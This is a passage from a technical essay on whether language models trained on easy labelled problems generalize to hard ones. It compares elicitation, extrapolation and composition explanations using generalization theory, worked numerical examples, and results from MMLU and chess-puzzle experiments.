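The full theorem adds an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled questions grows.

The first term is the error rate on new easy problems. The second term, ½*d*, is the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in H, between how often the pair disagrees on easy problems and how often it disagrees on hard ones. The third term, λ, is the lowest sum of easy and hard error rates that any single predictor in H can achieve. If no predictor does well on both sets, λ is large, and training on easy problems can't be expected to produce a predictor that does well on hard ones.

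To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the best joint predictor. On hard problems, the error rate of *h* is at most that of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½*d* higher than on easy problems, where the two can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

Suppose *h* is wrong on 5% of easy problems, ½*d* is 10 points, and the best joint predictor is wrong on 2% of easy problems and 6% of hard ones, so λ is 8 points. Then *h* is wrong on at most 5 + 10 + 8 = 23% of hard problems. Measuring λ requires some hard labels, but estimating *d* requires only unlabelled questions. Ben-David and colleagues estimate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimated divergence.

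This is a serious problem when easy and hard questions barely overlap. Third-grade and college questions, for example, can be told apart by vocabulary alone. Suppose H contains a predictor that answers "yes" to every college question and "no" to every third-grade one, and another that always answers "no". They agree on every easy question and disagree on every hard one, so ½*d* is 100 points. The theorem then guarantees only that the error on hard questions is at most 100%, which is true of any predictor. A large enough H nearly always contains such a pair. In that case the bound gives no reason to expect the model to succeed, although it still might.

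The bound is more informative when H is small, as it would be if the labels only selected among a few ways of answering that the model learned in pretraining. A good student and someone who guesses at random disagree on about half the questions at any level, so this pair adds almost nothing to the divergence. But a good student and a weak one might disagree on 5% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, which makes ½*d* at least 35 percentage points. These two would agree on all of ten easy questions about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). So even if the elicitation explanation is correct, the easy labels may not be what makes the model answer like the good student. Something else would then have to favour the good student's answers, such as a general tendency to answer truthfully once the prompt contains only correct answers.

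### Many rules fit the same easy cases

One might hope to do without a comparison of distributions and rely on the fact that neural networks usually generalize well. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove that this can't work for networks in general. They consider networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, where a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If some test inputs lie at a distance from all the training inputs, there is a network that outputs exactly zero on the training distribution and has an arbitrarily large average output on the test distribution. It is a bump, flat everywhere except around a point that the training data never reach. Adding the bump to a perfect solution produces another network that fits the training data perfectly. (For simplicity, their proof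 assumes inputs of unit length.)

No number of easy examples can exclude that second network. Which of the two networks results depends on the training procedure, the architecture or the way the inputs are represented. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the representation. One of its experiments uses two curves, *x*² and 4^(*x*−1). Both equal 1 at *x* = 1 and 4 at *x* = 2, and they differ by at most about a quarter between those points. At *x* = 10, the first is 100 and the second is 262,144.

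The researchers drew noisy points between 1 and 2 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of *y* against the logarithm of *x*, which builds in the assumption that the curve is a power of *x*. This assumption determined how the fitted curve continued beyond 2, and the data had little effect. When the points came from *x*², the average relative error between 2 and 10 was 3.2%. When they came from the exponential, the fitted curve still followed *x*², with an error of 5.6% against *x*² and 99.8% against the exponential.

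More data can help if the two curves differ at all inside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues prove that any test for telling them apart is right with probability at most Φ(√*n* ε / 2σ) for at least one of the curves. Here *n* is the number of points, ε is the typical difference between the curves inside the range, σ is the size of the noise, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If ε is a tenth of σ, the limit is Φ(0.5), or 69%, with 100 points and practically 100% with 10,000. With Dong and Ma's bump, ε is zero, so no amount of data helps.

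A change of representation can turn extrapolation into interpolation. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on sin(*x*) between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. The relative error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. An identical network that received sin(*x*) and cos(*x*) instead of *x* had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. These two inputs place every *x* on a circle, and the test points fall on the same circle as the training points. The same change of inputs reduced the error of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, from 226.2% to 0.1% without any change to its weights.

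Something similar may happen inside a language model. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretraining can map inputs with similar meanings to similar representations, so that inputs outside the range of the labelled data have representations inside it. The wording of a college question would then be unfamiliar, but its activations would resemble those of a third-grade question. If a probe trained on easy questions succeeds on hard ones for this reason, the generalization comes mainly from pretraining and the result counts as elicitation. This is hard to check directly because activations have thousands of dimensions and the probes had only 160 labelled questions.

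### Straight lines outside the training range

The bump shows only what a network could do. Xu and colleagues studied what gradient descent normally produces in ReLU networks. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which adjusts weights in small steps that reduce the error. They proved that the network's predictions quickly approach a linear function along any straight line from the origin once the line leaves the training range. At distance *t*, the slope differs from its final value by an amount of order 1/*t*.

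The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. But the researchers also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and straight lines fitted their predictions outside the training range with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) above 0.99.

With a single input *x*, it is easy to see why. A network with one hidden layer computes a sum of terms of the form *a* × ReLU(*wx* + *b*). Each term is flat on one side of a breakpoint and a sloping line on the other, so the sum is a chain of straight segments. Suppose we fit such a network to *x*² on the interval from −1 to 1. With enough segments, the fit can be as close as we like. At *x* = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2, so the last segment has a slope of about 2, and beyond the data the network continues along it:

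prediction = 1 + 2(*x* − 1) = 2*x* − 1

At *x* = 3, the line 2*x* − 1 gives 5, but the true value is 9. The error is *x*² − (2*x* − 1) = (*x* − 1)², the square of the distance past the edge at *x* = 1. It is 0.01 at *x* = 1.1, 1 at *x* = 2, and 100 at *x* = 11. In practice, the last segment is slightly flatter than this line. If it runs from *x* = 0.8 to *x* = 1 and meets the curve at both ends, its slope is 1.8, and the prediction at *x* = 3 is 4.6.

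More data between −1 and 1 would not fix this. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the same effect for networks fitted to *x*² between −3 and 3. Extra points help the network place its breakpoints better inside the range, but outside it the network still extends its last segment forever.

A person who knows that the curve is a quadratic can do much better, because three exact points determine a quadratic everywhere. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in neural networks. A two-layer network extrapolated quadratics well when it used units that square their input instead of ReLU units. A four-layer version did not, because stacking the layers produces polynomials of higher degree. Knowing only that the curve is smooth can also help. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives error rates for extrapolating smooth functions, and how far beyond the data these rates hold depends on how smooth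 the function is.

Xu and colleagues prove, in the same idealised limit, that a ReLU network can extrapolate correctly when the true function is linear, but only if the training data cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when the training data held one input constant or restricted some inputs to positive values. In practice, the same problem arises when a feature never varies independently of the others. If every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert, a network can't learn from them what a camel looks like on grass. Likewise, if all the easy problems are short, the model can't learn from them whether length matters.

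### When the architecture matches the algorithm

Linear functions are a small class, yet some networks extrapolate on complicated tasks. Xu and colleagues explain this by algorithmic alignment, a match between the network's structure and the steps of an algorithm that solves the task. If the architecture already performs the nonlinear steps, the trainable parts need to learn only the linear ones, which they can extrapolate beyond the training data.

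Their main example is finding the shortest route through a network of roads. The Bellman-Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the distance from the start to each town *u*:

*d*ₖ(*u*) = min over neighbours *v* of [ *d*ₖ₋₁(*v*) + *w*(*v*, *u*) ]

Here *w*(*v*, *u*) is the length of the road from *v* to *u*, and *d*ₖ(*u*) is the shortest distance from the start to *u* using at most *k* roads. If one neighbour is 3 km from the start with a 4 km road to *u*, and another is 5 km from the start with a 1 km road to *u*, the update gives min(7, 6) = 6 km.

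A graph neural network has the same structure. Each node receives messages from its neighbours, a small network processes each message, and the node combines the results. If the node takes the minimum, the small network only has to learn to add two numbers, which is a linear function. The graph network can then handle larger maps and longer roads than those it trained on. Graph networks more often add the messages up, so the small network has to imitate the minimum with a nonlinear function, which it can do only inside the training range.

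In the experiments, networks that took the minimum extrapolated much better than networks that took the sum, although the choice mattered less inside the training range. Errors were also higher when the training maps had very few or very many roads. Xu and colleagues proved their hypothesis only for a simpler task, finding the largest number of connections that any node has.

The right input features can help a network extrapolate, just as the right architecture can. The researchers trained a network to predict how objects move under gravity and gave it a precomputed term for the pull between each pair of objects, based on their masses and positions. This term added no information, but it left only linear steps to learn, and the network extrapolated better to new masses and distances.

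In each of these cases, someone who understood the task built the difficult part into the network. Designers of language models can't do this for every subject. But if pretraining produces suitable features, a few easy labels could be enough to teach the model a simple rule over them. The model would then be extrapolating from the labels, but it would rely on features it already had.

### New combinations of familiar features

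Dong and Ma also have a positive result, which concerns composition more than range. Suppose the correct answer is a sum of separate contributions, *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ can be any functions. A model of this form can predict the answer for combinations of *x*₁ and *x*₂ it has never seen. For example, if feature values A and 1 give 3, A and 2 give 5, and B and 1 give 4, then changing A to B adds 1, so B and 2 must give 6.

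There are two conditions. Every individual value has to occur in training, so the three examples above don't help with a third letter, C. The training combinations also have to be linked. If training contains only A with 1 and B with 2, there is no way to separate the effect of the letter from that of the number.

Dong and Ma extend this to continuous features. Suppose two features have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and each feature separately has the same distribution in training and testing. Then the mean squared difference between two models of this form is at most 2/(1 − |ρ|) times as large in testing as in training. This factor is 4 at a correlation of 0.5 and 20 at 0.9, and there is no limit when the features are perfectly correlated. In a simulation, a model with the additive structure had a loss of 0.00118 on the new distribution, compared with 0.01235 for an unrestricted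 network, though their training losses were almost equal.

### From short inputs to long ones

Recent theory deals with length generalization, which is whether a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones. Transformers are the architecture behind most language models, and in them each position in a text gathers information from other positions. Length is a convenient measure of difficulty for theorists because it is exact and has no upper limit.

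Much of this work uses C-RASP, a simple programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. The same program works on strings of any length. To check whether a string contains more *a*'s than *b*'s, a program counts both and compares them. To check that brackets match and nest at most four deep, it verifies that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4 at every position and 0 at the end.

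*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program, and finds the same division between tasks with and without such a program in real training results. Transformers can represent some tasks outside C-RASP but do not reliably learn them in a form that generalizes to longer inputs. The guarantee assumes an idealised learner. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, it holds in the limit, as a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs settles on a single algorithm. It does not specify how long the training inputs must be.

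Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first estimates of that length, for transformers with one or two layers. They argue that training on short inputs is enough when each long input has the same effect on the model as some short one. For example, a string with 6,000 *a*'s and 4,000 *b*'s has the same proportions as one with 6 *a*'s and 4 *b*'s. If a model's output depends only on the proportions and is right for the short string, it will be right for the long one. But no short string has proportions of 5,001 to 4,999, so tasks that depend on such fine distinctions need longer training examples.

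For C-RASP as a whole, no general method can work out in advance how much length is enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves this for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. If we could compute a sufficient length from a program's size, we could find out whether any two programs always agree by comparing them on every string up to that length. The paper shows that we could then also decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which mathematicians have proved impossible in general. The theorem doesn't imply that transformers fail on long inputs.

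A limit exists if the transformer rounds all its numbers to a fixed precision, as real computers do, but this limit can grow exponentially with the size of the program. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a smaller, polynomial limit by measuring the length of strings after compression.

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) combine the length of the examples with their number. They prove that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on all strings up to some length *C*, they agree on all strings. Agreement on shorter strings alone does not guarantee this. For instance, one rule might accept strings that start with *a* and later contain a *b*, and another might also require a second *a* after the *b*. Both rules reject every one-letter string, so a learner that sees only one-letter strings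 can't distinguish the rules, however many it sees.

Just above the threshold, informative examples are still rare. For random strings of two letters and *C* = 10, the formula guarantees that at least 1 in 1,024 strings of length 10 are informative, and at least 59% of strings of length 20. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of examples needed for the guarantee by a factor of about 600. This suggests that in easy-to-hard training, slightly harder problems can help far more than a larger supply of very easy ones. The thresholds are of little practical use for language models, because for a model the size of Llama-2-70b, the formula for *C* gives a length far beyond any real text.

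### What a difficulty axis has to be

The positive results all rely on knowing what changes between training and testing and what stays the same. For them to apply to easy-to-hard generalization, the difficulty axis, the scale that orders problems from easy to hard, has to meet two conditions:

- It is a measurable direction in the input or in the model's representation of it, so that the easy problems have a definite edge and we can tell how far beyond it a hard problem lies.
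- The correct answer depends on the problem in the same known way on both sides of the edge, for example as a linear function, a sum of separate contributions, a count, or one step repeated many times.

The easy problems must also be varied enough to exclude other rules, and the model must be of a type that continues the rule correctly. Aguilar and colleagues likewise say that a suitable representation, a suitable type of model and sufficient coverage are all necessary.

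**Digits in a sum** meet both conditions. The number of digits is visible in the question, and column addition repeats the same step at every length: add two digits and the carry, write down the last digit of the result, and carry the rest. This step has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and sums of three-digit numbers include all of them. But a rule that ignores everything beyond the third column fits those sums equally well. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers with up to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, though training on 30-digit numbers was enough for models to add 60-digit ones.

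**Reasoning steps** qualify when every step is of the same kind. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* uses "easy-to-hard generalization" to mean applying the same procedure at greater complexity, such as going from three-step plans to five-step ones. Finding shortest paths is another example, and Izzo and colleagues cite work in which graph networks learned the Bellman-Ford algorithm for paths of any length. But *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) reports that error compounds with distance from the training range, even for a method that covers the distance in several small shifts.

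The steps in ordinary word problems are less uniform. A six-step problem in GSM8k may need a percentage or a unit conversion that no two-step problem contains, and the solver has to work out which step comes next. The number of steps also depends on the solution, since a problem can have several solutions of different lengths. Theory therefore applies to only some tasks whose difficulty is measured in steps, and researchers have to check which operations the easy problems include.

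**School grade** fails the second condition because no known rule leads from third-grade answers to college ones. Someone who has learned that metals conduct electricity can't work out the entropy of an ideal gas from that. School grade arguably fails the first condition too, because it records when a curriculum introduces a topic, not a feature of the question that a rule could follow. Kordi and colleagues used a finer scale, ranking their questions with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. But their ranking reflects how solvers performed, so it doesn't identify such a feature either.

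Extrapolation across grade levels could satisfy both conditions if grade were a direction in the model's activations and a single linear probe separated right from wrong answers all the way along it. For that to happen, the unchanged model would already have to represent correct and incorrect college answers differently, which requires the relevant knowledge. The best case for extrapolation on this axis therefore depends on elicitation.

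**Rarity of a fact** can in principle be measured by counting how often the fact appears in the pretraining text, though not from the question alone. It fails the second condition completely. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France doesn't help a model work out that the capital of Tuvalu is Funafuti, and a model could know every common capital and believe anything about the rare ones. Labels for common facts can show the model what kind of answer to give, and it can sometimes guess a rare fact from a name or a language. Apart from such guesses, if training on common facts improves a model's answers about rare ones, the model must have learned the rare facts in pretraining.

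## What each explanation predicts about the difficulty gap

The difficulty gap is the distance on the difficulty axis between the training problems and the test problems. In its simplest form, elicitation predicts that this distance makes no difference to how well easy labels work. The argument treats the base model as a collection of predictors, meaning ways of answering questions that it learned in pretraining. It has three premises:

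1. The base model can already produce correct answers to the hard problems.
2. The easy labels determine which of its predictors the model uses.
3. That predictor is the same at every level of difficulty.

If all three are true, easy and hard labels select the same predictor, so the model gives the same answers to the hard problems either way. Hase and colleagues describe this as eliciting knowledge "in a hardness-invariant way".

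Let A(*s*, *t*) be the accuracy on problems of difficulty *t* after training on labels of difficulty *s*, and let U(*t*) be the zero-shot accuracy. Under the three premises A(*s*, *t*) doesn't depend on *s*, so it equals A(*t*, *t*), and the supervision gap recovered is

SGR = [A(*s*, *t*) − U(*t*)] / [A(*t*, *t*) − U(*t*)] = 1

as long as hard labels help at all. Accuracy itself can still fall steeply as *t* rises, because even the best predictor in the model may get fewer of the harder problems right. So an experiment that trains on easy problems and reports only accuracy on harder and harder tests can't check the prediction. It also needs a model trained on hard labels at each level.

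### Whether the base model can answer the hard problems

One obvious objection is that the first premise assumes what the argument needs to show. Sampling many answers to each problem from the base model can test the premise independently if the problems have free-form answers, such as long numbers, that a model is unlikely to guess. This test doesn't work for multiple choice, because a model guessing at random among four options will be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

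A defender of elicitation can reply that the SGR may be high even if the premise is only partly true. Suppose a model answers 40% of hard questions correctly zero-shot and has latent knowledge of the answers to another 20%. Training on ten easy labels brings out that knowledge and raises its accuracy to 60%. Ten hard labels do the same but are too few to teach the rest of the subject, so the SGR is 100%. If the comparison model instead trains on 50,000 hard labels, it also learns new material and reaches 80%. The SGR then falls to 20/40, or 50%, even though accuracy after training on the easy labels is still 60%.

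The reply is sound, but it limits what a high SGR can show. With small training sets, SGR is high whenever easy and hard labels both only elicit what the model already knows, even if it knows very little. Even large sets of hard labels may work partly by elicitation. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models learned the codes for medical terms more accurately when the pretrained model already had some latent knowledge of them.

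### Whether easy labels settle which predictor the model uses

Donoway and colleagues argue that if a model has only a few candidate ways of responding, a single diagnostic example can be enough to choose between them. But an easy example is diagnostic only if the candidates produce different answers to it.

Suppose a model has two latent predictors, a strong one that is always right and a weak one that is right on 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. Ten random easy labels fail to separate them if the weak predictor also gets all ten right, which has a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. With 160 easy labels, the probability drops to 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 0.04. With ten random hard labels, it is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006.

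To turn this into an SGR, suppose the model starts out equally likely to use either predictor and stays that way if the labels don't separate them. Its expected accuracy on hard questions is 80% before separation and 100% after it. With *n* labels of either kind,

SGR = (1 − 0.98ⁿ) / (1 − 0.6ⁿ)

This is 18% for ten labels and 96% for 160. Every correct answer in the example comes from a predictor the model already had, so the example involves only elicitation. Even so, ten easy labels give much worse results than ten hard ones.

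If pretraining favoured the strong predictor, perhaps through a general tendency to answer truthfully, accuracy would be higher but the SGR in this example would not. If the model starts out nine times as likely to use the strong predictor, its zero-shot accuracy on hard questions is 96%, and ten easy labels still provide only 18% of the small improvement that ten hard labels do.

Ten easy labels could recover 95% only if the predictors agreed on no more than about three-quarters of the easy questions. A good student and someone guessing among four options agree on about a quarter of the questions, so ten labels would easily separate them, but ten labels would rarely separate a good student from a slightly weaker one. So if elicitation explains the high recovery from ten-example prompts, the prompts probably rule out crude alternatives such as guessing, unless the wording of the questions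 also helps the model choose.

The easy set can show which predictor is right only if it contains items on which the predictors disagree. Here only one easy question in 50 is such an item, but an experimenter who knew which questions these were would need just one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) bases a training method on this idea. It gives the example of photographs that show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds both fit every photograph, but the label on a picture of a cow in the desert shows which is right. The method trains several predictors that fit the labelled data and makes their answers on unlabelled target data as unrelated as possible. Someone then labels the target items on which the predictors differ most, and in one image task a single such label was enough.

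Those extra labels come from the target data, which in an easy-to-hard experiment would be the hard labels nobody has. But researchers could use unlabelled hard questions to find predictors that disagree, then look for easy questions on which the same predictors also disagree. If the predictors agree on every easy question, no choice of easy labels will help tell them apart.

The example above is also generous in assuming that one predictor never makes a mistake, so that a single disagreement settles the matter. When both make mistakes, we have to compare their error rates. Lee and colleagues prove that

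*m* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to pick the best of *N* predictors with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best two. For two predictors and a 4% chance of failure, this comes to 58 labels if their error rates differ by 40 points, as on the hard questions, and about 23,000 if they differ by two points, as on the easy ones. Fewer may do in practice, since the formula gives an upper limit.

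Easier questions will often separate predictors less well, and this can produce a decline with distance even under elicitation. Here is the same calculation with three illustrative rates of agreement on the training questions, keeping 60% agreement on the hard ones:

| Training questions | Agreement | SGR, 10 labels | SGR, 160 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third grade | 99.5% | 5% | 55% |
| Eighth grade | 98% | 18% | 96% |
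| High school | 90% | 66% | 100% |

A falling SGR therefore doesn't prove extrapolation. If the decline comes from a shortage of diagnostic questions, adding easy labels should remove it.

### Whether the predictor is the same at every difficulty

A base model learns from text by people with different levels of knowledge. One of its predictors might imitate a bright nine-year-old, who gets every third-grade question right and almost every college question wrong. Answer keys also differ by level. A key for younger pupils may list "no square root" as the answer for a negative number, while a college key gives imaginary roots. Training on easy labels could therefore select a predictor that is correct by the standards of an easy exam but not a hard one.

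Hase's account lends some support to this objection. If examples also indicate the level of the task, as he suggested to Filan, third-grade examples indicate the wrong level.

One reply is that if examples work partly through activations that track truth, as Hase and colleagues suggest, that part of their effect should not vary with difficulty. Another is that the test question also provides a cue. A question about the entropy of an ideal gas clearly belongs to a college exam, so the easy labels may only have to show that the answers should be correct. If so, adding a line to the prompt identifying the test as a college exam should help a model given third-grade examples more than one given college examples. This would be a simple test, because the added line contains no physics and no rule for working out the answers.

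### Why distance matters under extrapolation

If the model instead learns a rule from the easy problems, its error depends on how far beyond them the test problems lie and on how the correct answer changes along the way. Take a model that matches the correct rule's value and slope at the edge of the easy range and then continues in a straight line. At a distance *D* past the edge, its error is at most

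½*MD*²

where *M* is the largest curvature (the size of the second derivative) of the correct rule between the edge and the test point. For *x*², *M* is 2 and the error is *D*², as in the network example in the previous section. For a straight line, *M* is 0 and there is no error at any distance. Extrapolation therefore predicts a decline only where the correct rule departs from the one the model continues, and a flat SGR doesn't rule it out.

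On problems with many steps, small differences in the learned rule add up. Suppose a model trained on easy labels gets 4% of steps wrong and a model trained on hard labels gets 2% wrong, that mistakes are independent, and that the zero-shot model solves no problems. On three-step problems, the two models get 88% and 94% right, for an SGR of 94%. On ten-step problems, they get 66% and 82% right, for an SGR of 81%. If both kinds of labels selected the same predictor, the error rates per step would be equal and the SGR would stay at 100%, even though accuracy would still fall with length.

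A clean test has to keep the solution method the same while the problems get harder. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, does this for what it calls exploratory generalization, training a model on simple problems from one template and testing it on more complex problems from the same template. Problems from different school grades differ in subject matter as well as complexity, so a drop in performance across grades could just mean that the model lacks the necessary facts.

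### When selecting a predictor is itself extrapolation

The two explanations may be compatible. A probe trained on easy questions learns a direction in the model's activations that separates right answers from wrong ones. If the activations for hard questions lie in a different region, applying that direction to them is extrapolation, even when all the knowledge comes from pretraining.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simplified version of this problem. A pretrained model turns the input into a few features, and both the features and the correct answer are linear functions of the input. The test inputs vary in directions that the training inputs don't. If the features are perfect and the training data vary along all of them, a probe makes no errors even on those test inputs. If the features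 are imperfect, the bound on the probe's error grows in proportion to the error in the features, and it also grows when the training data hardly vary along some of the features.

For example, suppose the correct answer is 3*x*₁ + 3*x*₂, where *x*₂ is always zero in easy problems and *x*₁ is always zero in hard ones. If pretraining has produced the feature *x*₁ + *x*₂, the probe only has to learn to multiply it by 3. It can learn this from the easy problems, and it will then be right on every hard problem. If the feature is instead *x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂, the probe still learns a multiplier of 3 from the easy problems, but its answer to a hard problem is 2.4*x*₂. The error is 0.6*x*₂, which grows as the hard problems get further from the easy ones, even though the probe fits the easy problems perfectly.

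Fine-tuning can introduce an error of this kind even when the features start out perfect. Suppose the feature starts as *x*₁ + *x*₂ with a multiplier of 1, and gradient descent can change both. The easy problems contain no *x*₂, so training never changes its weight in the feature. In the limit of very small steps, the multiplier and the weight on *x*₁ both rise to √3, about 1.73. Their product is 3, which is right for easy problems, but the answer to a hard problem is only 1.73*x*₂. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear networks. On ten image tasks with shifted test data, they found that probes averaged 66% accuracy and fine-tuned models 59%. How much distance matters may therefore depend on the training method as well as on where the knowledge comes from.

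The useful distance is the one in the model's representation, which may have little to do with the human scale of difficulty. Easy and hard questions can be close in representation if their activations overlap, or if they differ only in directions that don't affect the choice of answer. The activations do seem to differ, since Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, found that linear probes can predict human difficulty ratings from them, with a correlation of about 0.88 on competition mathematics problems.

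This difference may still be harmless. The probe that Hase and colleagues used only compares the scores *w*·*z* of the answer choices. If harder questions shift the activations for all four choices by the same vector *d*, each score changes by *w*·*d* and their order stays the same. But the same shift could change the answers of a probe that calls a single statement true when its score passes a fixed threshold, because it could move every statement's score to one side of the threshold.

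Difficulty causes more trouble if it changes the direction that separates right from wrong. If the directions for easy and hard questions are 60 degrees apart, the probe picks up only half of the separation on hard questions (cos 60° = ½). Third-grade and college questions could be close in this sense if the model represents "this answer fits the question" the same way for both. But problems that people find equally hard can be far apart for a model. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* reports almost no transfer, or even negative transfer, when the same procedure appears in a different form.

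Elicitation and extrapolation can both be true of one experiment, because elicitation concerns where the answers to hard problems come from, while extrapolation concerns how learning from easy labels carries over to those problems. They still conflict when someone claims that the difficulty gap never matters, or that the model worked out the hard answers from a rule in the easy data.

### Composition

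A third possibility is composition. The parts of the solution come from pretraining, as in elicitation, but the base model has never put them together. Hase described a similar view to Filan. He suspects that pretraining supplies some of the right building blocks and that language models are getting better at combining them from partial supervision.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) illustrates the idea with a model that learns from several experts, each of whom knows only some of the facts about an invented world. Some questions need one fact from each of two experts, so no single expert could answer them, but the model might if it stores what it learned from all the experts in a common internal form.

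Composition differs from applying the same rule for more steps. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tests the two separately using chains of facts, such as a person's employer and then that employer's home city. In one test, the model must chain facts that it has learned but never seen in a chain. In the other, the chains are longer than any in training. A model could pass the first test and fail the second.

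If composition explains the generalization, the SGR should depend on the number of parts and on whether easy problems show how to join them, while school grade itself should matter little. Researchers can also compare accuracy on the whole problem with accuracy on its parts. If a model gets each of four parts right 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, it should solve about 81% of the combined problems (0.95⁴). If it solves only 30%, it lacks the ability to combine the parts, and recalling each part better would hardly help.

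### What would tell the explanations apart

The simple elicitation argument predicts a flat SGR on any difficulty scale, provided that the model has the knowledge. Extrapolation predicts a decline on scales that track a real change in the problem, such as the number of steps, and a much smaller decline on a loose proxy such as question length. Results on scales based on model performance are harder to interpret, because these scales classify as hard the problems that models tend to get wrong, which are also where the base model is most likely to lack the knowledge. Kordi and colleagues used such a scale, so the limited generalization they found could reflect missing knowledge as much as the difficulty gap between training and test problems.

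Training on hard problems and testing on easy ones also helps distinguish the two explanations. If labels only select a predictor the model already has, hard labels should work as well on easy problems as easy labels do. If the model learns a rule from the labels, the rule may generalize better from hard to easy than from easy to hard. For example, long additions contain every step that short ones need, but short additions never show a carry into the tenth column.

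The two explanations differ most clearly on problems that the base model can't solve. Elicitation predicts that easy labels won't help with these, whereas under extrapolation they can help if the easy problems reveal the rule. A network trained from scratch is the extreme case, since it has no latent knowledge to elicit. If it solves hard problems after training on easy ones, it must have extrapolated or combined what the easy problems taught it. Failure is less informative, because the architecture or the training data may just have been unsuitable for learning the rule.

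The last column below lists results that can't decide between elicitation and extrapolation.

| What changes | Elicitation predicts | Extrapolation predicts | Composition predicts | Both elicitation and extrapolation allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the difficulty gap | A flat SGR, if the easy questions separate the predictors | A decline that depends on how the correct rule changes | A decline as problems need more new combinations | A flat SGR, or a gradual decline |
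| Number of easy labels | A few are enough if they are diagnostic; more can close a remaining gap | More help outside the easy range only if rival rules differ inside it | More help if they show new ways of joining the parts | Large gains from the first few labels, then little change |
| Choice of difficulty scale | Little effect where the model has the knowledge | A decline on scales that follow a change in the rule or the features | A decline on scales that count parts | A high SGR on a scale loosely related to what problems require |
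| Base-model competence | Easy labels help only with hard problems the model can already solve | Easy labels can help even with hard problems it can't solve | Competence on the parts matters most | Better results from stronger base models |
| Training from scratch | Failure on hard problems | Success if the architecture and the easy problems suit the rule | Success only if the easy problems teach the parts and how to join them | Failure on hard problems |

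## Measurements across difficulty gaps

If easy labels only select a predictor that the model already has, they should work about equally well however hard the test problems are. When researchers widened the difficulty gap in steps, easy labels mostly became less useful, and over wide gaps they sometimes made models worse. But these declines have several possible causes, and most of the experiments can't distinguish between them.

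### From third grade to college

Hase and colleagues gave Llama-2-70b examples from lower and lower school grades and always tested it on the college questions from MMLU. With high-school examples, the supervision gap recovered (SGR) was 97%. It fell to 74% with eighth-grade science questions from ARC and to 57% with third-grade ones. SGR also declined somewhat with the other training methods.

The drop from 97% to 74% is hard to interpret because the high-school examples came from the same dataset as the test and the eighth-grade ones did not. The drop from 74% to 57% is a fairer comparison, since both sets of examples came from ARC, but it is small in terms of accuracy. Ten randomly chosen examples raised the model's accuracy on the whole MMLU selection by 8.5 points. If college examples add about as much on the college questions, the 17-point drop in SGR amounts to 1.4 points of accuracy,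 or about nine of the 603 questions. If switching prompts changes whether the answer is right on 10% of the questions, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 points, almost as large as the difference itself. Averaging over several prompts, as Hase and colleagues did, reduces this error somewhat.

This is therefore weak evidence of a decline. The 57% can also be compared with Hase's rough estimate that trivial questions produce about half of the benefit of easy examples. Third-grade science questions may add little beyond that, in which case they mostly cue the model to answer correctly and in the right form.

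On the other difficulty scales, easy training examples were usually only slightly worse than medium ones. Hase and colleagues also tested models on easy questions after training on hard ones. Hard training examples worked better on some datasets and easy ones on others, so the results don't show the consistent advantage for hard data that extrapolation might produce.

### Chess puzzles

Chess puzzles offer a finer scale. The website Lichess rates each puzzle based on which players solve it. In the standard Elo system, a player has even odds of solving a puzzle that matches their own rating, and every additional 400 points divides those odds by ten. Someone who solves 800-rated puzzles half the time would solve 2000-rated ones about once in a thousand attempts.

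In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned base models of several sizes from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, then tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. They tried six cutoffs, from 800 to 1300 in steps of 100. Each training set contained 50,000 puzzles, except the one for the lowest cutoff, for which only 25,000 were available. The models had to give the first move of each solution. Their pretraining had included games between players rated at least 1800, so they could already play chess.

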